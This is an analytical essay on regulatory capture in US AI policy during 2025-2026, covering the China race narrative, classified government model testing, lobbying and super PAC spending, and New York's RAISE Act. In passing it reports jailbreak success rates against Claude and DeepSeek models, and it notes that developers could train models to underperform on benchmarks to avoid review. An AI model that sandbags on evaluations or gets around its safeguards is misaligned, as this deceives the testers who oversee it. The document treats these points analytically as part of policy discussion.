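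Honest analysts also overestimated the Soviet missile force. Those at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, got their estimates only from the Air Force. They thought they were being cautious when they checked their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles, because they did not know that other agencies expected 50. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviet Union was extremely secretive, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, later suggested on tape that Eisenhower's administration had helped spread the idea, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

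The participants differed in how they treated contrary evidence. Eisenhower had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. The CIA slowly lowered its estimates of Soviet missiles as the expected tests failed to happen. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries, a claim no photograph could have disproved.

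### From the Action Plan to "we need to win"

*China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), an opinion piece from July, argues that today's equivalent of Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. By then the Trump administration had been citing the race as the reason for its AI policy for well over a year. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, and his advisers then asked the public for proposals for an AI Action Plan.

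OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a submission that opens by quoting that order. Trump already believed the US was in a race with China, and OpenAI listed what it said winning would require. It asked for relief from state laws, 781 of which it said had been proposed that year, in return for voluntary cooperation with the Commerce Department. It asked for the right to train on copyrighted material, without which it said "the race for AI is effectively over". It also cited competition with China in asking for faster security approval for government purchases and quicker permits for power lines. Some of these arguments have merit. A state can more easily enforce its laws against a Californian company than a Chinese one, and Chinese developers probably do train on whatever data they can get. But an argument based on the Chinese threat deserves more scrutiny when it supports nearly everything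 a company asks for than when it sometimes counts against the company.

The submission was also a change of position for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for AI regulation many times (Fortune, 2025). Google's proposals also pointed towards less regulation (Silicon Republic, *US AI Action Plan*, 2025). Politicians were making the same case. That year Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and companies use the language of national security strategically to bring it about. It is persuasive about the effect of this language but less so about the motive, since a politician who sincerely feared China would use the same words.

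The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. That October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed its recognition that keeping the country's lead in AI depended on chips, data, talent and energy. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. The plan recommended withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, which falls well short of overriding those rules, and OpenAI had noted that only Congress could do that. OpenAI had also proposed a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Within months, the Commerce Department had renamed the institute and made it the industry's main point of contact. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had described the administration as "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. The front door fits Carpenter and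 Moss's test better than anything else in the plan, although officials who wanted to help American companies could have thought of it themselves.

In October 2026 Kupor told Curi that "we need to win", the one goal that the administration's factions shared. He also said that the government had to take people's concerns about AI seriously, and that the president wanted a safe path forward as long as innovation was not held up. But he did not say what would count as winning, and without a definition officials can never conclude that the country is far enough ahead to allow a slower check.

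### Decisions for and against the companies

The US government loosened some AI rules after the race story appeared. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order asking developers to evaluate their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. A few weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that building would win the future. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety work. This fits the claim that the story softened oversight, but Trump had other reasons to cancel his predecessor's order, and did so before OpenAI sent in its list.

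Belief in the race did not stop officials from tightening oversight once they saw a danger themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House with its skill at finding security flaws, though the administration still regarded beating China as an existential priority. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The story of a race may have made this review less strict, since officials had considered requiring clearance but settled for a voluntary process with a time limit.

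That September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused, citing the contest with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. If the companies controlled what officials believed about China, they should have been able to change it. They may have helped create a belief that they could no longer change, but in that case officials were no longer serving the companies' current wishes, and "capture" is the wrong word.

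Export controls are the usual counterexample, because officials cite the race to justify stricter rules. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has, with some reversals, tightened its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. In one reversal, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the announcement followed protests from industry and allied governments.

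A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to rent chips they cannot buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022. Suppliers also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

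The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, not the Commerce Department's export office, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement gives no reason, but the drafting may have been moved because Commerce both controls and promotes American exports. Nvidia was also in a weak position to object. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

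These controls cost chip makers and foreign data centres money, so they are good evidence that chip makers have not captured export policy. They are much weaker evidence about frontier AI developers, which buy chips and compete with the Chinese companies that the rule cuts off. OpenAI asked in 2025 for strict chip controls on China to continue. A better counterexample comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to users abroad, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Officials cited national security for a decision that directly hurt a frontier developer. Politicisation could also explain the decision, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier.

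### When is agreement not capture?

The best defence of the officials is that the rivalry is real, and that officials and developers who see the same threat and reach the same conclusion have not corrupted each other. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at some tasks, such as coding the visible parts of websites, though Moonshot said it trailed them overall. Since February, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of American use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, up from an average of 11% the year before, according to Straight Arrow News.

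Critics doubt that there was a race to begin with. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who stood to gain from it, and that the real race was between American companies. Kimi K3 has weakened this argument, since Chinese developers are now clearly strong competitors. But their strength does not prove that the Chinese government is racing to build superhuman AI, or that a month of US government testing would give it the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, so a Chinese sprint in 2027 would not prove that American officials were right to describe a race in 2025.

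Officials who sincerely fear a rival should change course when they learn something new about it, as they did after the release of Kimi K3. In 2025 the administration had shelved proposals to restrict Chinese models for fear of stifling innovation, but the release reopened the debate. David Sacks opposed a ban, saying it would serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. He often argues against regulation, but his refusal to protect the two largest developers from foreign competition is some evidence that they have not captured him.

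Good news about the race would be a more revealing test than an alarming release, because officials and companies both tend to react to bad news about China. If the November chip rule works, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and an official who opposes long safety reviews because the lead is narrow should then accept longer ones. An official who instead cites the wider lead as proof that hurrying works would, like the officers who believed in missiles hidden in monasteries, hold a view that evidence can't change.

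To run this test, outsiders need to know what officials believed about the lead before each decision. The 1960 missile estimate at least recorded the Army's and Navy's dissents, so historians could later see who had been wrong and what each service had stood to gain. An AI equivalent would be a dated estimate of how far behind China is, drawn from agencies with different interests and including their dissents. OpenAI itself proposed in 2025 that the government measure American AI against its rivals'. The American testing unit could make this comparison if the administration let it publish.

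## What does classified work hide from outside scrutiny?

The American testing unit, CAISI, published some of its results until June 2026. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, comparing each model's scores on biological and cyber tasks with those of earlier models. The American testers also disclosed that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. In September 2025 the unit tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek alongside American ones. Using a common jailbreak, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

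### How the results became secret

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave three agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian bodies defend their networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role.

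A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI was expected to go on testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A turf dispute is therefore at least as good an explanation for the pause as pressure from industry, especially as OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

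The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The order's deadlines had passed by then, so the work of carrying it out no longer explained the pause. ABC News was still reporting on 8 November that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

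The unit has continued to publish on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test released in October by the company Scale AI. In late November the unit asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Outsiders can therefore learn how the unit thinks people should run a test, but not how any particular model performed.

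The public lost less information about American models than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so the 2024 reports depended on goodwill. Both of the evaluations that Budd cited, the second from May 2026, were of DeepSeek's models. Those reports made American companies look good, so ending them does not obviously favour those companies. But the halt came just as models such as Mythos were alarming officials, and if the unit now finds a serious weakness in one of them, the public will hear about it only if the developer discloses it.

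### Why secrecy makes capture easier

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. Suppose a government test wrongly rates a model as safe, and each researcher who reads the full report has a 2% chance of noticing the error. If 200 researchers read it, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only ten people have clearance to read it, but each is expert enough to have a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices falls to 65%. If six of those ten work for the developer and would keep quiet, the chance that anyone reports the error is at most 34%.

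The cleared group is also likely to lean towards the industry. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's workforce, have been fired or have quit since Trump took office, though its acting director plans to hire 300. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order does not explain how the agencies will staff the tests. Agencies without enough specialists will turn to the developers, and an academic who could contradict a developer's engineer will usually have no clearance. The NSA also has its own interest in these models, since parts of it have used Anthropic's Mythos 5. It now decides which models need extra review, and the public cannot see its reasons.

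Researchers and journalists cannot examine the voluntary framework for reviewing models either. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which officials finished at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" things "to everyone". Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on people briefed on them. The framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run, and only those that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. A source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)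 said the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 advocacy groups argue that this secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because officials showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. This is a version of Stigler's barrier to entry, but a weak one so far, because open models are exempt and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework too. The secrecy would disadvantage a smaller company that was about to catch up and could not find out what the government would expect of it.

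The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It soon received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework itself, for which it now claimed the exemption for national security secrets (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). Either the framework had been classified since August or the official's earlier remark was imprecise.

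In most of the other withheld records, the government tells AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before its release. It withholds these records partly on grounds of commercial confidentiality, because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. Early access is valuable to these customers, and therefore to the developer that sells it. The scheme's stated purpose in the order is to protect critical infrastructure, which gives Carpenter and Moss's test an unusually clear benchmark. But without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether the access went to hospitals and power companies or to the developers' best clients.

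A court could order the government to release the records, but American judges usually defer to officials who swear that disclosure would harm national security. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in the leading case on such refusals, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the decision without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of the aircraft itself might once have been sensitive. Even if so, secrecy had also hidden evidence of the Air Force's negligence.

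Classification also makes dissent dangerous. Government engineers who doubted the Atomic Energy Commission's cooling models could testify in public hearings and talk to a reporter. An official who disclosed a classified test result this way could go to prison under the Espionage Act, or lose the clearance the job requires. The lawful route is a complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. A developer's cleared staff face the same restrictions, so an engineer who thought the government had missed a danger could not warn the public either.

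### Overseers who hold clearances

Inspectors general can see far more than the public because the Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles them to all of their agency's records. A few department heads, including the defence secretary, may stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must then explain the decision to Congress. Much of what is known about the SEC and Bear Stearns comes from an inspector general's audit. But audits come late, and inspectors general have had less job security since Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

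The intelligence agencies must also keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Members of Congress do not need a clearance to attend classified briefings, although their staff do. Members are less able to judge what they hear, because they cannot show a classified test to an independent computer scientist and ask whether it is any good. A small committee that alone shares an agency's secrets can also become the agency's ally, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

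Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Leaving out GAO is a serious omission because it has technical staff and secure facilities and regularly publishes its work, though Congress can still ask it to investigate. The Pentagon also ended the public reports of its independent weapons testing office in August 2026, while defending cuts to the office as a way to save money, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The halt at CAISI may therefore have more to do with this administration's general attitude to published tests than with anything AI companies did.

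Agencies tend to keep too much secret even without pressure from industry. In 1997 a commission created by Congress and led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that American officials classified far too much. It estimated that two million officials and a million people in industry could classify information, and described secrecy as a form of government regulation that the public cannot see. Officials may be prosecuted for releasing something harmful but face no penalty for withholding something harmless. The commission wanted Congress to set the rules for classification by law, but Congress left them mostly to the president. The estimate is nearly thirty years old and the commission did not study AI, but the incentives and the president's control remain the same.

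### Reasons to keep tests secret

Some details should stay secret. A cyber benchmark is in effect a list of the attacks the government knows how to look for, and even Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that publishing it would help adversaries work out which attacks the government would miss. Publishing the prompts testers used to get past a model's safeguards would let others do the same until the developer fixed the weaknesses. With biological weapons, even identifying the step where a model helped most could show an attacker which problem to ask it about.

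Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to game the tests. A company that knew the tasks in a benchmark could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score would let it avoid a review. This is a reason to hide the tasks from developers as much as from the public. However, the order allows officials to share assessments with developers, who have the strongest motive to game the tests.

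Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A developer is more likely to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if it trusts the testers not to leak the results to rivals or to lawyers who might sue. Bank examiners keep their ratings confidential partly to avoid causing bank runs. Anthropic's work with METR is some evidence that confidentiality helps, because the company shared internal data with evaluators who had agreed to let it redact the published report. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the testing unit after it published their results in 2024, though those models were much less dangerous than today's. Candour also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

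These are reasons to withhold tasks, prompts and unfixed flaws, but they do not justify withholding all of a civilian unit's results or a framework that sets out how companies should deal with the government.

### What officials could release safely

Britain, which faces the same dangers, publishes more. In May 2024 UK AISI published test results for five large language models, identified only by colour names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from many models and found, for instance, that they now completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The public can learn from such summaries how quickly the danger is growing, and they don't help attackers much. They are less useful for guarding against capture, because readers cannot tell from anonymous results whether testers were gentler with one company.

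Outsiders would need a short public record of each test, with names, to check for favouritism. Parts of that record already exist. Forlini (2026) mentions in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its model 3.5 Flash Cyber.

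| Fact | What outsiders could check with it | Risk of releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place, and when | Whether the government tests similar models alike | Very low, and companies sometimes announce it themselves |
| Its scope: broad subjects, length, whether testers could remove the safeguards | Whether one developer had an easier test | Low if the record stops at broad subjects |
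| Who ran it: the agencies, the number of testers, and any with ties to the developer | Conflicts of interest | Low without individual names, which could help foreign spies |
| Whether the developer followed the testers' advice | Whether testing changes anything | Real while a flaw remains open, and low once it is fixed |

The last fact matters most, because the framework is voluntary. The Brennan Center points out that no rule covers what happens if 30 days run out while testers and a developer still disagree, and the developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the administration. If that happened in secret, the public would know only that the government had reviewed the model, and might well take this as approval. Security researchers have a workable way to handle unfixed flaws. They tell the software maker privately, then publish the flaw after a fixed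 period, often 90 days. Testers could likewise publish, after a fixed period, how many of their recommendations the developer had accepted.

Even with a public record, outsiders would have to rely on testers whose detailed work they could not see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers. But they depend on the Pentagon, so they would guard better against capture by a company than against politicisation.

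To justify withholding the 30 documents in the lawsuit, the government had to list them with their dates. Even without the documents' contents, the list shows that messages clearing trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who would get early access to these models before they had finished writing the rules.

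## How strong is the evidence that AI policy has already been captured?

Much of what governments do with AI developers is secret, so researchers have looked for capture in sources such as news reports, public comments on proposed rules, spending disclosures and interviews with policy experts. They have strong evidence that AI companies try to influence policy and have the means to do so, but much less evidence that the companies have turned particular decisions against the public interest, partly because there are still few decisions to study.

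### What the studies measured

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said companies were using agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials attend to. Experts identified direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and information management, or control over what officials know, in 9.

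Most of these experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence they had. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect big companies. Their answers also show how hard it is to agree on a benchmark. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. The counts reflect what well-placed people noticed, not how much any channel of influence changed policy. The interviewers had also shown each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before Trump's second term and before AI companies and investors set up their own campaign groups.

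The most alarming study is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

How the team chose the articles affected what it found. It drew 25 from a collection it had built up while following the subject, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Two trained readers coded each article separately, using a shared codebook. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and had none in common for the other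 35, then settled their differences by discussion. With that much initial disagreement, the categories are too loose for the total of 249 to mean much.

Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. Outside the framing of public debate, the two most common mechanisms were disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%). A company that breaks a privacy law has captured the regulator only if the regulator lets it off under the industry's influence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes beyond their data. The study is more useful as a checklist of mechanisms and a record of the arguments that accompany industry pressure, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

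Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a more specific idea, that companies capture agencies by supplying most of their information. When an American agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite and consider written public comments. The researchers collected 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After they removed very short comments, duplicates and attachments, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

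Businesses cited less in their comments than most other groups. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, those from civil society groups 2.3 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control of what regulators know.

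This is good evidence against one route to capture, but it doesn't address the most worrying one. Developers usually have no publication to cite for what they alone know about their unreleased models, and they can share it in a meeting. The study also measured what commenters supplied rather than what agencies did with it, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Agencies can cite a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

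### What the companies spend

Federal disclosures show that AI developers are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5m in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The older technology companies still spend more, with Meta alone spending $5.9m that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The totals do not show what a company lobbied for. Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, spent more than OpenAI in the first half of the year ($3.53m against $2.22m), according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times.

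Campaign spending is larger, and it is easier to interpret because the money goes to two opposing networks of super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1m. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

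Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180m in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to such groups. It argues that the industry is buying the policies it wants, but it treats donors who want opposing policies as a single bloc. A campaigner for AI safety made the same mistake when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

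Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him and that Public First spent about $15m for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3m, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation defeated Bores without gaining an ally.

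The two networks' spending did no better in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8m on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans either network backed also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may be the wrong measure, however. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, and that the biggest network was spending mostly in safe seats. Spending on a sure winner cannot change who wins, so its most likely purpose is to gain the winner's goodwill. A large fund can also influence policy without being spent, if legislators avoid a subject because they have seen what happened to Bores. Neither effect would appear in election results, and nobody has measured either one in AI policy.

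### Two opposite accusations

People who accuse AI companies of capture disagree about what the companies want. Critics of light regulation say the companies have bought inaction, while Trump's adviser David Sacks says large companies want rules to shut out their rivals, which is Stigler's version of capture.

Sacks directed this charge at a plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation:

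- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test and audit them.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems.
- Government and industry must control the pace of development at the frontier.

Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases.

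In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that supporting regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. Sacks responded by asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). One answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while an agreement among rivals to slow down could break antitrust law.

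Judging between the accusations means asking who would gain from a particular rule. If an audit costs $10m a year whatever the size of the company, a developer with revenue of $20bn spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50m spends 20%. If the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500m, the start-up is exempt and no company spends more than 2%. The same audit could therefore protect large companies from smaller competitors or burden only the large companies, depending on the revenue threshold.

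The wait is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and the law imposes a 75-day wait. If the wait applies to every model above a fixed level of ability, both companies lose 75 days and the lead stays at 90 days. If it applies only to a model stronger than any that already exists, the rival can catch up without waiting, and the lead shrinks to 15 days.

| Rule | Who gains | Accusation it supports if large developers ask for it |
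|---|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws and puts little in their place | The developers that state laws cover | They are buying inaction |
| Audits for every developer, whatever its size | The largest developers | They are shutting out rivals |
| Audits only above $500m in revenue | Smaller developers | Neither |
| A wait for every model above a fixed level | Whoever is ahead | They are shutting out rivals |
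| A wait only for models stronger than any that exist | Whoever is behind | Neither |

Some facts support Sacks. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost the company little and some of its competitors more.

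The rules Anthropic has backed so far don't fit the accusation well, though. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the company as a supporter of transparency laws. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500m, so it burdens Anthropic and spares the start-ups that Anthropic is supposedly trying to block. Sacks's charge also concerns a proposal, while Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a policy outcome. The administration that would have to adopt Amodei's plan opposes it, so the plan could at most be an attempt at capture.

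The same events are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies bought inaction. In September, the heads of several leading developers asked for limits and Trump refused. If money determined policy, one might expect the donors to get what they asked for. But the donors were asking for different things, and sometimes a single donor was. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints the Axios column. Brockman is also among the biggest donors to a network that campaigns for light regulation. Both positions could be sincere, since a person may want one national rule and object to fifty state ones. Judging by what the largest developers say, Sacks has the better case, but the industry's largest donations support his opponents' case.

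Congress also fails to pass laws on many subjects in which AI companies play no part. Members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to an American Action Forum count that POGO cites. If none of these becomes a law on frontier models, there is no final text to compare with what the companies wanted, and ordinary gridlock explains the result about as well as capture does.

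Wei and colleagues warn that some accusations of capture are self-serving, particularly those made by companies. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that refusing to regulate is foolish, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the rules. A legislator could accept all of Amodei's principles and still choose the thresholds without consulting him.

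### Applying the test to New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act is a good test because its final version can be compared with the bill the New York legislature passed in June 2025. That bill prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn of damage, and set fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the prohibition, caps the fines at $1m and $3m, and otherwise largely follows SB 53.

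Carpenter and Moss accept the settled wishes of a democratic majority as a benchmark for the public interest. Those wishes are fairly easy to show here, because both chambers had passed the original text by large margins. Someone defending the governor could reply that the same legislature agreed to the changes, or that nobody yet knows how to decide whether a model's risk is unreasonable. The benchmark therefore exists, but whether it represents the public interest is open to argument.

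Policy has clearly shifted. The maximum fines fell by 90%, and developers no longer face a state ban on releasing a dangerous model. Both changes moved toward what technology companies wanted, although many would have preferred no state law at all.

The industry's role in causing the shift is mostly inferred. When Hochul signed the bill, TechCrunch reported that she had proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry. This shows that companies lobbied before she proposed the changes, but not that their lobbying changed her mind. She had other reasons to scale the bill back. California had passed SB 53 in September, after New York's legislature had voted, and matching it would spare developers two sets of rules. Trump also signed an order aimed at state AI laws the same month that she signed the Act. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is weak evidence that the industry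 caused the shift, because the network spent its $8.1m on the primary the following year. The threat of such spending already existed when she signed, since the network had launched in August 2025 with about $100m, but there is no public evidence that it influenced her.

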